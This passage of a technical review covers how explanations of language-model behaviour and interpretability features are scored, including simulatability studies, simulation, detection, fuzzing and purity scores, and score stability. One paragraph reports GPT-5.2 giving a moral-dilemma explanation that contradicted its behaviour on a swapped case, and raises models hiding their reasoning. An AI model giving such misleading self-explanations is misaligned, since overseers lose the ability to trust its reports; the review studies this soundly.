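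The explanations helped most when the new question came with extra background facts, but the gain was only six points. When the new question reversed an assumption in the old one, accuracy rose from 36% to 40%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. Some explanations misled people who would otherwise have been right. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer wrongly concluded from it that the model would call police work dangerous.

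The researchers gave the same kind of task to language models, which they call judges. Explanations raised a weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 points and a stronger one's by about 15. Part of the gain may come from the procedure, since the judges, unlike the volunteers, could apparently decline to guess. A judge's predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, make the strongest case for self-explanations, using only language models as predictors. They gave 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, descriptions of patients, employees and other cases, and asked for a yes-or-no judgement with an explanation. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a similar case. Most earlier researchers had edited the inputs artificially, but Mayne and colleagues mostly used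 real cases that differed in no more than two details. They measured how much of the possible improvement the explanations achieved:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here *A* is the predictors' accuracy with or without the explanation, and NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, NSG is 30%, because the predictors make 30% fewer errors with the explanations. Across the 18 models, NSG ranged from 11% to 37%, which corresponds to a rise in accuracy of about 4 to 11 percentage points.

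Mayne and colleagues tested whether the explanations contained anything specific to the model by replacing them with explanations from models in other families that had given the same answer. The replacements worked nearly as well. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements, and the difference was smaller for the other four families. Mayne and colleagues see the consistent advantage of models' own explanations as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. It may be, but explanations from other models still produced roughly nine-tenths of the gain.

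*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* reports a similar result for questions about short passages of text. When a model reasoned step by step before answering, reading that reasoning made a judge 18 to 24 points more accurate at predicting the model's answer to another question. Explanations that the model wrote after answering added only 3 to 4 points. But Llama 3's reasoning also improved predictions of two other models' answers by about 18 points on average, compared with 24 for Llama 3 itself. The judge probably learned mostly about the passage and the question, which would help it predict any competent model. An overseer often needs to know how a particular model differs from others, and the explanations contain much less information about that.

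Explanations that help on average can still be seriously misleading in some cases. For the ten models that Mayne and colleagues checked, between about 6% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next case wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving and killing four women. It explained that it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men, though anyone who trusted its explanation would have predicted that it would let the car continue straight. Explanations helped least on moral dilemmas (a 6% gain) and most on diagnosing diabetes (a 43% gain). Mayne and colleagues say that their measure may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case, and that it is unclear whether the results would hold for a model trying to hide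 its reasoning.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is more sceptical. It argues that self-explanations are unlikely to come from genuine introspection and may be coherent but misleading. It also notes that the same model can answer the same question differently on different runs, so testing it once is not enough. Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect of this randomness for two models. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always knew the most likely answer would have achieved a gain of 78%, compared with 36% from the explanations. Randomness limits how much any explanation can improve predictions, but it doesn't account for most of the shortfall.

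### Language models as stand-in predictors

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, and Hase and Bansal's estimates had wide margins of error even with 2,166 responses. Many researchers now use language models instead of people to make the predictions. In 2025, Poché and colleagues tested 24,560 combinations of datasets, models, explanations and prompts with GPT-4o-mini for about seven dollars. They explained text classifiers through concepts, some of which came from sparse autoencoders. They gave the predictor, which they call a simulator, a few words associated with each concept and the concept's importance for each class. It predicted the classifier's output for new texts, in many cases after receiving some examples.

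When the prompts contained the real class names, such as "surgeon", Poché and colleagues found that the concepts made no clear difference. They suspected that GPT-4o-mini was classifying the texts itself and ignoring the explanations. When they replaced the names with labels such as "Class_0", the explanations produced a clear gain. Three simulators ranked the methods similarly, but Poché and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that people would rank them the same way. By Doshi-Velez and Kim's standard, which calls for experiments on people before a proxy is used, this proxy still needs validation.

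Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, repeated the experiment with other simulators and more kinds of explanation. They also tested the simulators with only a description of the task and the class names, without examples or explanations. The simulators still matched more than 70% of the classifier's outputs on several datasets.

This is surprising because the researchers had balanced the cases, as Hase and Bansal did, so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. A simulator that always gave the correct class would score only 0.5, so one that scores 0.7 must match at least 40% of the classifier's errors. The simulators seem to make many of the same mistakes as the classifier without knowing anything about it, perhaps because some texts are misleading or ambiguous for any model that reads them. Balancing the cases does not stop a simulator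 from scoring well through these shared mistakes.

Adding explanations changed few predictions. In one test, the classifier used short biographies to distinguish dentists, physicians and surgeons. One method explained "dentist" with a concept containing words such as "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth". Another gave a much less helpful concept that counted against the class and contained words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor". Yet both methods scored 0.712 on average. Telling the simulator to imitate the classifier, even when the simulator disagreed with it, generally lowered the scores. Explanations helped most when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance.

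Hiding the class names creates another problem. In 2026, Poché and colleagues added a baseline in which each "concept" was the name of a class, so "Class_0" might be explained as "surgeon". The baseline contains no information about how the classifier reaches its outputs, yet it beat every real method they tested. The simulator could already recognize a surgeon's biography and only needed the matching label. A real concept such as "Dentistry, teeth" can also reveal which class a label stands for, which may partly explain the gains from 2025.

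These simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering. A stronger simulator might make better use of explanations, or it might be so good at the task that explanations would help it even less. Poché and colleagues recommend using several simulators, more cases that the classifier gets wrong, tasks that a simulator cannot easily solve alone, and a baseline that reveals only the labels. Language models score feature descriptions by predicting the feature's activations, which avoids part of the problem because there is no class name to guess from. Measuring how much a description contributed still requires comparing these predictions with the same model's predictions without the description.

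## How is the prediction of a feature's activations scored?

The usual way to score a feature description is to have a language model predict the feature's activations from the description, then correlate the predictions with the real activations. OpenAI introduced this simulation score for neurons in 2023, and most scores used today are variations on it or attempts to fix it.

### From active passages to a correlation

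The procedure needs a model to study, an explainer that writes the description, and a simulator that makes the predictions. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, summarize how OpenAI did it, with a version of GPT-2 as the model under study and GPT-4 in both other roles:

1. The researchers ran 50,000 passages through GPT-2 and recorded a neuron's activation at every token.
2. They showed the explainer the 20 passages in which the neuron was most active, with the activations, and asked for a short description.
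3. They gave the simulator the description and other passages, without the activations, and asked it to predict the activation at each token.
4. They calculated the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

The correlation is Pearson's:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(s_i - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2}}$$

Here *aᵢ* is the real activation at token *i*, *sᵢ* is the predicted one, and the bars mark averages. *r* is 1 if the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, around 0 if the two are unrelated, and negative if the predictions are high where the activations are low. Doubling every prediction doesn't change *r*.

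The score depends heavily on the choice of passages. Most components are almost always inactive, so a random sample of text may contain hardly any activity to predict. OpenAI therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, which use a mixture of random passages and those where the component is most active, and this mixture became standard.

Just over 1,000 of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons, about one in 300, had descriptions that scored 0.8 or more. OpenAI said that most of these neurons were not very interesting and that the vast majority of its descriptions scored poorly. Atkinson and Feucht report that the average score in one layer was 0.147. The average rose to 0.718 when the researchers searched the same layer for directions that GPT-4 could describe well, instead of using the individual neurons.

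This suggested that neurons were the wrong thing to describe. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) applied the same score to features and found that features scored higher than neurons on average, though the advantage shrank in later layers. Among the descriptions of the first five features in one dictionary, "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which is worse than no description.

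### A description that is half wrong

A small example shows what a respectable correlation can hide. Take the phrases "don't stop singing", "don't stop there", "bus stop" and "stop sign", and count each word as one token, which makes ten. The example feature has an activation of 1 at "stop" in the first two phrases and 0 everywhere else. A simulator whose description says only "the word 'stop'" predicts 1 at all four uses of the word. Half of its positive predictions are wrong. The average activation is 0.2 and the average prediction is 0.4, so

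$$r = \frac{1.2}{\sqrt{1.6 \times 2.4}} \approx 0.61$$

A researcher who tested the description only on the passages where the feature is most active would leave out "bus stop" and "stop sign". The predictions would then match the activations at all six remaining tokens, and the correlation would be 1.

Adding irrelevant text also improves the score. With another 990 words, none of them "stop", the correlation rises from 0.61 to 0.71, although the description is no better. Three other measures help to explain this. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of active tokens that the simulator correctly calls active, which is 100% here. Specificity is the share of inactive tokens that it correctly calls inactive. This was 75% in the short text and is 99.8% in the long one. Precision is the share of positive predictions that are right, and it stays at 50%. For a feature that is rarely active,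 and predictions that are simply on or off,

$$r \approx \sqrt{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{precision}}$$

A description that finds every active token but is wrong three times out of four when it predicts activity can therefore still score 0.5.

The formula treats sensitivity and precision alike. An overly narrow description that finds only half of the active tokens but raises no false alarms would also score 0.71. The bias towards broad descriptions comes from the choice of passages. A sample full of active passages contains many chances to miss an activation but few chances to predict one wrongly, because the false alarms would occur in passages outside the sample. Gao and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as dictionaries grow and their features become more specific.

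*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) used networks that process images as well as text to test whether a score falls when someone deliberately makes a description too broad. For a network that classifies pictures of places, the correlation fell at least 99% of the time on ordinary samples but only about half the time on top-and-random ones. The top-and-random samples revealed overly narrow descriptions much more reliably, with the score falling in 83% to 95% of cases. In some other settings they also revealed more than 90% of the broad descriptions, so the weakness depends on the component and the data. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes a similar point about a model of protein structure. If a feature responds to an amino acid only in certain surroundings, the simulation score will reflect this only if the sample includes enough places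 where the amino acid occurs and the feature is inactive.

### Detection, fuzzing and purity

Paulo and colleagues proposed treating a description as a classifier that separates passages where the feature is active from passages where it is not. A feature is inactive in almost all text, so they thought it more important to predict whether the feature is active than how strongly.

For their detection score, a language model identifies which of several passages activate the feature, but not where. Their main tests used 100 active passages, ten from each tenth of the range from weakest to strongest, and 100 inactive ones, so guessing would be right half the time. This method fixes two faults of the usual simulation score by counting inactive passages as much as active ones and including weak activations as well as strong ones. It is also much cheaper: scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages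 each would cost about $590 with Llama 3.1 70B, compared with $3,600 for the cheaper of two simulation methods.

Unlike detection, fuzzing tests whether a description predicts where in a passage the feature is active. The researchers mark some words in each passage, and a language model judges whether the marked words fit the description. Fuzzing costs about as much as detection, but the two scores can differ sharply. One feature was described roughly as responding to linking verbs, mostly in formal or descriptive writing. It scored 0.9 on fuzzing because the model recognized verbs such as "is" when they were marked. It scored only 0.43 on detection because nearly every passage contains such a verb, and the model could not tell which passages activated the feature.

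People's ratings of how well descriptions fitted particular passages had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. The raters had already seen where the feature was active, which made their task easier than predicting its activity.

Fuzzing is flawed too, because the number of marks can reveal whether a passage is marked correctly. In the procedure that EleutherAI described, a correctly marked passage has as many marks as the feature has active tokens, while every wrongly marked passage gets the average number. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) found that a rule that counted marks and ignored the description scored 0.969 on stored fuzzing tests, compared with 0.838 for language models that had the description. Removing this clue from the tests did not change the level of one model's scores, so that model was probably not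 using it. The paper does not conclude that published rankings of features are wrong, but it recommends printing beside every score the best result achieved without a description.

Purity reverses the roles of feature and description. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, have a language model rate how clearly each passage expresses the description, drop the doubtful cases, and sort the rest by the feature's real activation, highest first. Purity is the average precision of this list:

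$$\text{AP} = \sum_j (R_j - R_{j-1})\,P_j$$

At each position *j*, *P* is the share of passages so far that match the description, and *R* is the share of all matching passages found so far. Suppose two of twenty passages contain "don't stop". If the feature is most active in those two, they come first in the list and purity is 1. If it is even more active in two passages about chemistry, the matching passages come third and fourth, and purity falls to ½ × ⅓ + ½ × ½ ≈ 0.42. A low value can reveal that a feature has other meanings that the description leaves out. This can happen even when the simulation score is high. Among 1,000 neurons of a Llama model, Puri and colleagues found that the 10% with the best simulation scores had lower purity than the whole group.

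None of these repairs fully deals with "the word 'stop'". The table shows what each score would make of that description.

| Score | What the language model does | When a broad description loses points |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts an activation for each token | When the sample includes other uses of "stop" |
| Detection | Says which passages activate the feature | When the inactive passages include other uses of "stop" |
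| Fuzzing | Says whether the marked words are right | When a wrong mark happens to fall on another "stop" |
| Purity | Rates how well each passage fits the description | When the sample includes other uses of "stop" |

Random passages rarely contain the relevant word, so testing on them will often miss that a description is too broad. For example, Puri and colleagues found a feature for the expression "under someone's belt" whose description was just "belt", and its purity was still high. A different test, which they call clarity, revealed the error. A language model writes new passages from the description, and the researchers check whether those passages activate the feature. A passage about leather belts would not. In a similar test, EleutherAI found that many descriptions led to passages that failed to activate the feature. But this test can also miss an error, because a model asked to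 write about "stop" might write only "don't stop".

Researchers can also look for near misses on purpose. Paulo and colleagues suggest taking them from passages that activate similar features, though they did not use this method in their main scores. *From Input to Output* (2026) scores a description on how much of the feature's activity it covers and how well it excludes near misses. It combines the two scores with a harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low.

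Scoring these predictions still has no single standard. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has a model sort documents into bands by how strongly they should activate a feature, then reports the rank correlation between the predicted and true bands. The paper calls this a "simulation score", although the model makes one prediction per document instead of one per token. Two papers can therefore report simulation scores that measure different things.

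### Does a feature get the same score twice?

Even a well-designed score is of little use if it changes whenever someone repeats the test. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured how much the four scores change. They took features from autoencoders for two language models, Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B, aiming for about 250 features per test. They varied one thing at a time, using four collections of text, five random draws of active passages, two explainers and three paraphrases of each description. For comparison, they scored three autoencoder architectures.

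Together, these procedural choices accounted for more of the variation in every score than the architecture did, for both models. The random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia-160M according to the paper's main text, or 50% according to its appendix. The architecture accounted for less than 7%. If a researcher tests two autoencoders once each and one scores higher, the difference may therefore come from the samples drawn.

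Average scores can hide changes in which features score best. On Pythia-160M, the average simulation score stayed between 0.57 and 0.71 across the four collections of text, and the average detection score between 0.66 and 0.69. But the ten features with the best simulation scores on one collection were no more likely than chance to be among the best ten on another. Differences between the collections could explain some of this, since a feature for legal terms may be easy to predict in court reports and hard to predict in computer code. However, drawing a new sample from the same collection changed the top ten just as much, and such differences can't explain that.

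To measure stability, van der Ben and colleagues used the intraclass correlation (ICC):

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance between features}}{\text{variance between features} + \text{variance within features}}$$

The ICC is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. If one feature scores 0.8 every time and another scores 0.3 every time, the ICC is 1. If both score anywhere from 0 to 0.8 depending on the run, the ICC is close to 0, and a single score is almost no evidence of which feature has the better description. Estimates can be slightly negative, which in practice means zero. By convention, values below 0.5 are poor and values of 0.75 or more are good. In each table cell, the first number is for Pythia-160M and the second is for Apertus-8B.

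| Score | ICC across draws of passages | ICC across paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.86, 0.93 |
| Detection | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.82, 0.93 |
| Fuzzing | 0.35, 0.16 | 0.24, 0.27 |
| Purity | −0.01, −0.08 | 0.65, 0.85 |

One Pythia feature had nearly the same description in all five draws. The printed wording was identical in three of them, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions". Those three descriptions received simulation scores of 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01, and the other two received 0.50 and −0.18. If a laboratory accepted only descriptions that scored at least 0.7, this feature's description would pass on only one of the five draws.

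An unstable score therefore cannot establish that a particular feature's activations are predictable, even if the average for the whole dictionary is good. Picking the feature with the highest score makes the problem worse, because the highest of many unstable scores is probably due partly to luck.

The last column of the table is the best evidence for the scores. When the researchers kept the test passages the same and only reworded the description, simulation and detection scores barely changed. These scores seem to depend on a description's meaning rather than its phrasing, as they should. Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, which might have inflated the results, but when GPT-4o-mini wrote them, the ICC on Pythia was still 0.80 for simulation and 0.87 for detection. Fuzzing failed this test whichever model wrote the paraphrases.

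Scores could also be steadier than the middle column suggests. The average simulation score on Pythia-160M ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across the five draws. If features had varied independently, those differences would mostly have cancelled out over more than 200 features. Something must have affected all the features in a draw together, perhaps the way the researchers chose the test passages, and a better design might remove it. The paper also describes predictions for each token, but its printed simulation prompt calls for one number per passage, so the result may not apply fully to OpenAI's original method. Finally, the detection test used only about ten active and ten inactive passages, a tenth as many as Paulo and colleagues used, so a single answer could move the score by 0.05.

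van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the test with new draws and reporting the ICC. Averaging the repeats also helps, provided that the score has some stable part to begin with. By the standard formula for averaged measurements, a detection score with an ICC of 0.18 would need about 14 draws to reach 0.75. For a simulation score with an ICC of zero, no number of draws would be enough.

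## How accurately can activations be predicted from a description?

People and language models can predict fairly well which inputs activate a component most strongly. They do much worse with weaker activations, which are far more common. When EleutherAI used descriptions to predict which of an autoencoder's features were active at a token, nearly all of the features predicted to be active were inactive.

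### People predicting units in image models

The first experiments in which people predicted activations inside a network used image classifiers, and participants worked from example images instead of descriptions. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) studied units of the image classifier Inception V1, which are groups of neurons that detect the same pattern in different parts of the image. Participants saw reference images that activated a unit very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. They were right 92% of the time when the references were photographs, and 82% of the time when the references were synthetic images generated by an algorithm to activate the unit as strongly as possible. Without references, they did little better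 than the 50% expected from guessing. Participants who knew this kind of network well did no better than those who didn't.

These figures are close to an upper limit, because Borowski and colleagues designed the task to maximize performance and took the new photographs from the two extremes of the unit's activation.

A year later, some of the same researchers set a counterfactual task in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021). They covered a square of a photograph in one of two places, one where it reduced the unit's activation as much as possible and one where it reduced it as little as possible. Participants chose the version that they thought would still activate the unit strongly. They got 60% right without reference images and between 66% and 68% with them, whatever kind they saw. The references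 helped people recognize the sort of image that activates a unit, but were much less helpful for identifying which part of the image mattered. For example, if a unit responds to feathers, its reference photographs will probably all show birds, and nobody can tell from them whether the unit responds to the feathers, the beak or the sky.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports the largest of these experiments, with more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine models. With photographs as references and new images from the extremes of each unit's activation, people were right about 80% of the time, and newer or larger models were no easier to predict than Inception V1. The researchers then repeated the test on two models with less extreme new images, from around the 99th percentile of each unit's activation.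 Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs as references, and almost to chance with synthetic images. The units that people predicted best in the first test were often not the most predictable in the second.

In a collection of a million images, ten thousand activate the unit more strongly than an image at the 99th percentile. The reference images came from roughly the top two hundred, so people had to generalize from a tiny group of images to a much larger one.

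Predicting activations from a description is difficult partly because a unit can respond to different things at different strengths. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) found a unit whose strongest activations came from snow and skiing, while its weaker ones came from dog-like animals. Someone who had seen only the top images would have no reason to expect the dogs. A unit can respond to such a mixture even if its activations form one smooth distribution, with no separate peak at the top. This weakens the argument by Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) that their harder test was fair because each unit's activations formed such a distribution.

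Weaker activations also affect the network's performance. Oikarinen and Weng switched off the units of an image classifier one at a time and measured how its performance changed on each of 50,000 images. The 100 images that most activated a unit accounted for an average of only 1.5% of its total effect, and the top tenth of images accounted for 31%. A description that fits only the top images therefore leaves out most of the unit's effect.

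### People and sparse autoencoder features

Features from sparse autoencoders should be easier to predict than neurons, because the autoencoder is meant to separate concepts that share neurons. People do find features easier to interpret. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), researchers looked at images that activated a feature or a neuron, without knowing which, and rated whether they could interpret it. They rated features higher in every layer, and so did 16 people from outside the field. But neither group had to predict activations, and Hase and Bansal had found that people's ratings of an explanation did not show whether they could predict the model's behavior.

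Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, asked people to predict activations, though only for two features. Participants looked at five bird photographs, each divided into 16 squares marked with low, medium or high activation, and wrote down what they thought the feature responded to. They then predicted the level of every square in ten new photographs. The average correlation between their predictions and the real levels was 0.51 for a feature that responds to branches and 0.63 for one that responds to water. A Gemma language model scored 0.66 and 0.88, although it read only captions of the squares.

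Most participants correctly named branches and water, much as Gemma did, so their lower scores came mainly from trouble applying the concept. One wrote that they could not tell what distinguished medium from high activation. The results probably overstate how well people in general would do, since the researchers dropped five of the original 21 participants, mostly because their descriptions were missing or too vague. Chiaburu and colleagues also found that people and Gemma tended to do well on the same images, with a correlation of 0.62, but with only 14 images the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87.

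Early comparisons between language models and people mostly tested which wrote better descriptions. In its 2023 project, OpenAI also had contractors write and evaluate descriptions of neurons, and reported that GPT-4's descriptions were worse than those written by people. GPT-4 was also worse than people at predicting activations from a description, according to Atkinson and Feucht. They describe two other projects in which the machines did slightly better. SASC, which uses a language model to summarize the phrases that activate a component, wrote descriptions of directions in the language model BERT that scored higher than people's. MAIA runs its own experiments on image neurons, and human judges marginally preferred its descriptions to those written by people. All of these systems are several generations old, so the human advantage that OpenAI found may well have disappeared.

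Tests in which people predict the activations of language-model features are rare. *C2R* (2026), a paper about training better autoencoders, reports one with three annotators, who each made 450 predictions about 30 features. Their predictions matched those of GPT-5-mini 97.3% of the time. This is good evidence that a language model can stand in for people on this test, but it doesn't measure accuracy, because people and the model can make the same mistakes. The scores that features received from people and from GPT-5-mini agreed less closely, with a correlation of 0.74. This can happen when most features score about equally well, because a few disagreements are then enough to change their order.

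Descriptions can pass other human evaluations more easily. In *From Input to Output*, two of the paper's authors rated descriptions without seeing the system's scores. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) criticizes most human studies for checking only whether a description matches the inputs that most activate a neuron. Its own crowd study used three raters and 180 inputs per neuron, at about $2.20 per description, and still had an expected error of 20% to 25% in the resulting correlations. At that price, testing one description for each of the 16 million features in the GPT-4 dictionary would cost about $35 million.

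### Replacing an encoder with descriptions

In a follow-up to its 2024 work on feature descriptions, EleutherAI used language models for a much harder test of how much of the features' behaviour the descriptions capture. If the descriptions were good enough, a language model that read them could replace an autoencoder's encoder, and the decoder could turn its predictions back into activations for the original model to use. Nobody needs this replacement in practice, because the encoder computes the feature values exactly and with very little compute.

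The autoencoder came from one layer of Gemma 2 9B and had about 131,000 features, of which about 50 on average were active at a token. Llama 3.1 8B was given a 32-token passage and a feature's description, and judged whether the feature was active at the last token. For each passage, it judged every active feature and 1,000 random inactive ones. It recognized 42% of the active features (sensitivity), or about 21 of 50, and correctly rejected about 90% of the inactive ones (specificity).

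A specificity of 90% sounds good until one counts the inactive features. Of the 131,000 features, 130,950 are inactive, and wrongly calling 10% of them active produces about 13,100 false alarms. Only about one positive prediction in 600 would be right. In general, precision depends on sensitivity *s*, specificity *c* and the base rate *π*, which is the share of features that are active:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi)}$$

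On a balanced test, *π* is 0.5. With 100 active and 100 inactive cases, the predictor would get 42 hits and 10 false alarms, for a precision of 81%. At a real token, *π* is about 0.0004, and the precision of the same predictor with the same descriptions falls to 0.16%. The table shows how precision at a real token would change if specificity improved and sensitivity stayed at 0.42.

| Specificity | Correct hits | False alarms | Precision |
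|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 21 | 13,095 | 0.16% |
| 99% | 21 | 1,310 | 1.6% |
| 99.9% | 21 | 131 | 14% |
| 99.99% | 21 | 13 | 62% |

EleutherAI estimates that the replacement would need a specificity of 99.9% to 99.99%. Making the predictor more cautious doesn't achieve this. When the researchers counted only features that Llama predicted to be active with more than 99.9% confidence, about 170 remained, more than three times the correct number, and almost none of them were actually active.

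The AUC, another common measure, hides the problem in the same way. It is the probability that a predictor ranks a random active feature above a random inactive one. Here it was 0.82, where guessing would give 0.5. But if 18% of inactive features rank above a typical active one, that is more than 23,000 features.

Besides having a different base rate, the replacement reverses the usual balanced detection test. The predictor gets one passage and must decide which of 131,000 descriptions fit it, rather than getting one description and deciding which of several passages fit it. Many of those descriptions will sound plausible. At the word "stop", there could be features for commands, traffic, the ends of sentences and negated verbs, and a predictor that accepts every reasonable description will accept far too many. Ordinary text also contains many weak activations, and in EleutherAI's earlier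 tests accuracy on those could fall below 40%, compared with 76% overall.

Llama did even worse at predicting strength. Given an active feature, it had to rate the activation from 0 to 9. Its ratings correlated with the real activations at only 0.16 to 0.21, so they accounted for at most about 4% of the variation. Simulation scores are often much higher because they include tokens where the feature is inactive, so a predictor can score well just by telling active tokens from inactive ones.

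The missed features do less damage than you would expect from their number, because the predictor recognizes strongly active features more often than weakly active ones, and the strongly active ones have the most influence on the decoder's reconstruction. When the researchers kept only the most active fifth of the features at each token, the model's next-token predictions changed by the same order of magnitude as with the full autoencoder. They needed most of the active features to get a similar result when they chose features at random.

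This is compatible with Oikarinen and Weng's finding that a unit's strongest activations account for little of its effect. They compared many inputs for a single unit, whereas EleutherAI compared many features at a single token. A feature may be the most important feature at one token yet have most of its total effect at the many tokens where it is weakly active.

Identifying fewer than half of the active features was sometimes enough for the model to produce coherent text, but only when the researchers supplied the real activation values and did not ask the predictor to reject any inactive features. Even then, missing a few of the strongest features sometimes changed the model's predictions drastically. In preliminary experiments without this help, replacing the whole encoder almost completely destroyed the model's performance.

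### Features that miss inputs they should match

An accurate description can still lead to wrong predictions. For example, a feature may be active only on texts about harmful requests, yet inactive on many such texts. Anyone who looks at the passages where it is active will correctly conclude that it is about harmful requests, but will then expect it to be active on the other texts too.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tests how often this happens. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activated it and asked for ten similar ones. They define the feature's sensitivity as the share of the new passages that also activate it. This is closer to the precision of an ideal description than to sensitivity in EleutherAI's test, because it measures how often text that fits the feature activates it.

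Most features did well, and the average was 0.85 to 0.87 in autoencoders with a million features trained on the small model Gemma 2 2B. But a good score on the usual test for descriptions did not guarantee a good result. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on that test, 82 were active on at most half of the new passages, including 23 that were active on at most a fifth.

Some of GPT-4.1-mini's passages might have failed to activate a feature because they didn't really fit it. To check this, human annotators compared some of the failed passages with successful ones, without knowing which was which. They called 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the feature's known examples, compared with 83% of the successful ones, so the failures came mainly from the features rather than the passages.

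One known cause is absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. A feature for mathematics may stay inactive on a text about algebra because a separate algebra feature is active instead. Similarly, the "don't stop" feature could be inactive in song lyrics if the dictionary also had a feature for lyrics about not stopping. The description would then need an exception that no one could guess from the active passages. Tian and colleagues found lower average sensitivity in larger dictionaries, which contain more specific features. It was 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 features.

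The averages across all features may be even lower. The researchers tested only features for which they could find 15 active passages in two million tokens, and dropped those that often became inactive in shortened versions of the passages. In the largest autoencoders, these rules excluded 79% of features, including rare ones and ones that depend on a long context.

Tian and colleagues also found in early trials that adding automatically written descriptions to the examples made the new passages less likely to activate the feature. They think this was because some descriptions were too general. A reader with only the description may therefore predict activations less well than one with the examples.

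### Accuracy in 2026

Accuracy now depends mostly on the test. On the standard test that Tian and colleagues used, about two-thirds of the features they studied scored at least 0.9, although these were the more frequent and probably simpler ones. Scores are lower when the predictor must also judge how strongly a feature activates. Chiaburu and colleagues tested features from 27 combinations of autoencoder, image model and dataset, and the average simulation score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43.

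Better predictors would probably help, but weak predictors do not seem to be the main obstacle. EleutherAI raised sensitivity only from 0.42 to 0.44 by using a Llama model almost nine times as large. Giving the smaller model each description's fuzzing score raised sensitivity to 0.58, which suggests that predictors need information about how reliable each description is. In Chiaburu and colleagues' tests, a Gemma 4 model labelled as having 4 billion parameters scored about the same as one with 26 billion, though the captions may have limited both. EleutherAI's predictors date from 2024 and are far behind current models. A 2026 model might identify many more of the active features, but it would also have to cut false alarms at least a hundredfold.

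The usual tests include too few inactive passages to show whether a predictor has a very high specificity, which is the share of inactive passages it correctly labels as inactive. Barez and colleagues still present a procedure based on OpenAI's from 2023 as the classical way to write and check descriptions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a stricter procedure, in which one language model writes the descriptions and another tests them. It tests each feature on up to 50 active passages, 50 random inactive ones and up to 50 near misses, in which a similar feature is active. A predictor that gets all 50 random inactive passages right could still plausibly have a specificity of only 94%. To establish a specificity of at least 99.99% with 95% confidence, it would have to get about 30,000 inactive passages right with no errors.

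## Does knowing when a feature is active show what it does in the model?

Even a description that correctly predicts every activation might not explain how those activations affect what the model does. OpenAI gave an example when it released its descriptions of GPT-2's neurons. A neuron that is active at full stops could be a signal to start the next word with a capital letter, or it could be part of a count of the sentences so far. The description "full stops" predicts its activations equally well in both cases. The simplest way to tell them apart is to change the activation, for example by switching the neuron off. If the model then starts its sentences in lower case, the neuron probably affects capital letters. If it writes six sentences when a user asks for four, the neuron probably helps with counting.

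OpenAI also warned that even high-scoring descriptions could do very badly on unfamiliar text, because they "are simply describing a correlation". For example, a neuron described as responding to "full stops" may really respond to the ends of sentences. The description works well in edited prose, where nearly every full stop ends a sentence, but fails on version numbers such as "2.4.1" and on chat messages without punctuation. Good predictions on ordinary text are therefore weak evidence of what will happen under new conditions or when someone intervenes on the neuron, as they were for the kettle.

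### Testing the best descriptions of neurons

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8 in OpenAI's project. In their observational test, they treated each description as a claim that the neuron is active on everything that fits it and on nothing else. To look for false alarms, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and put each one in a sentence. To look for misses, they searched a large collection of text for places where the neuron was active and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the text there fitted the description.

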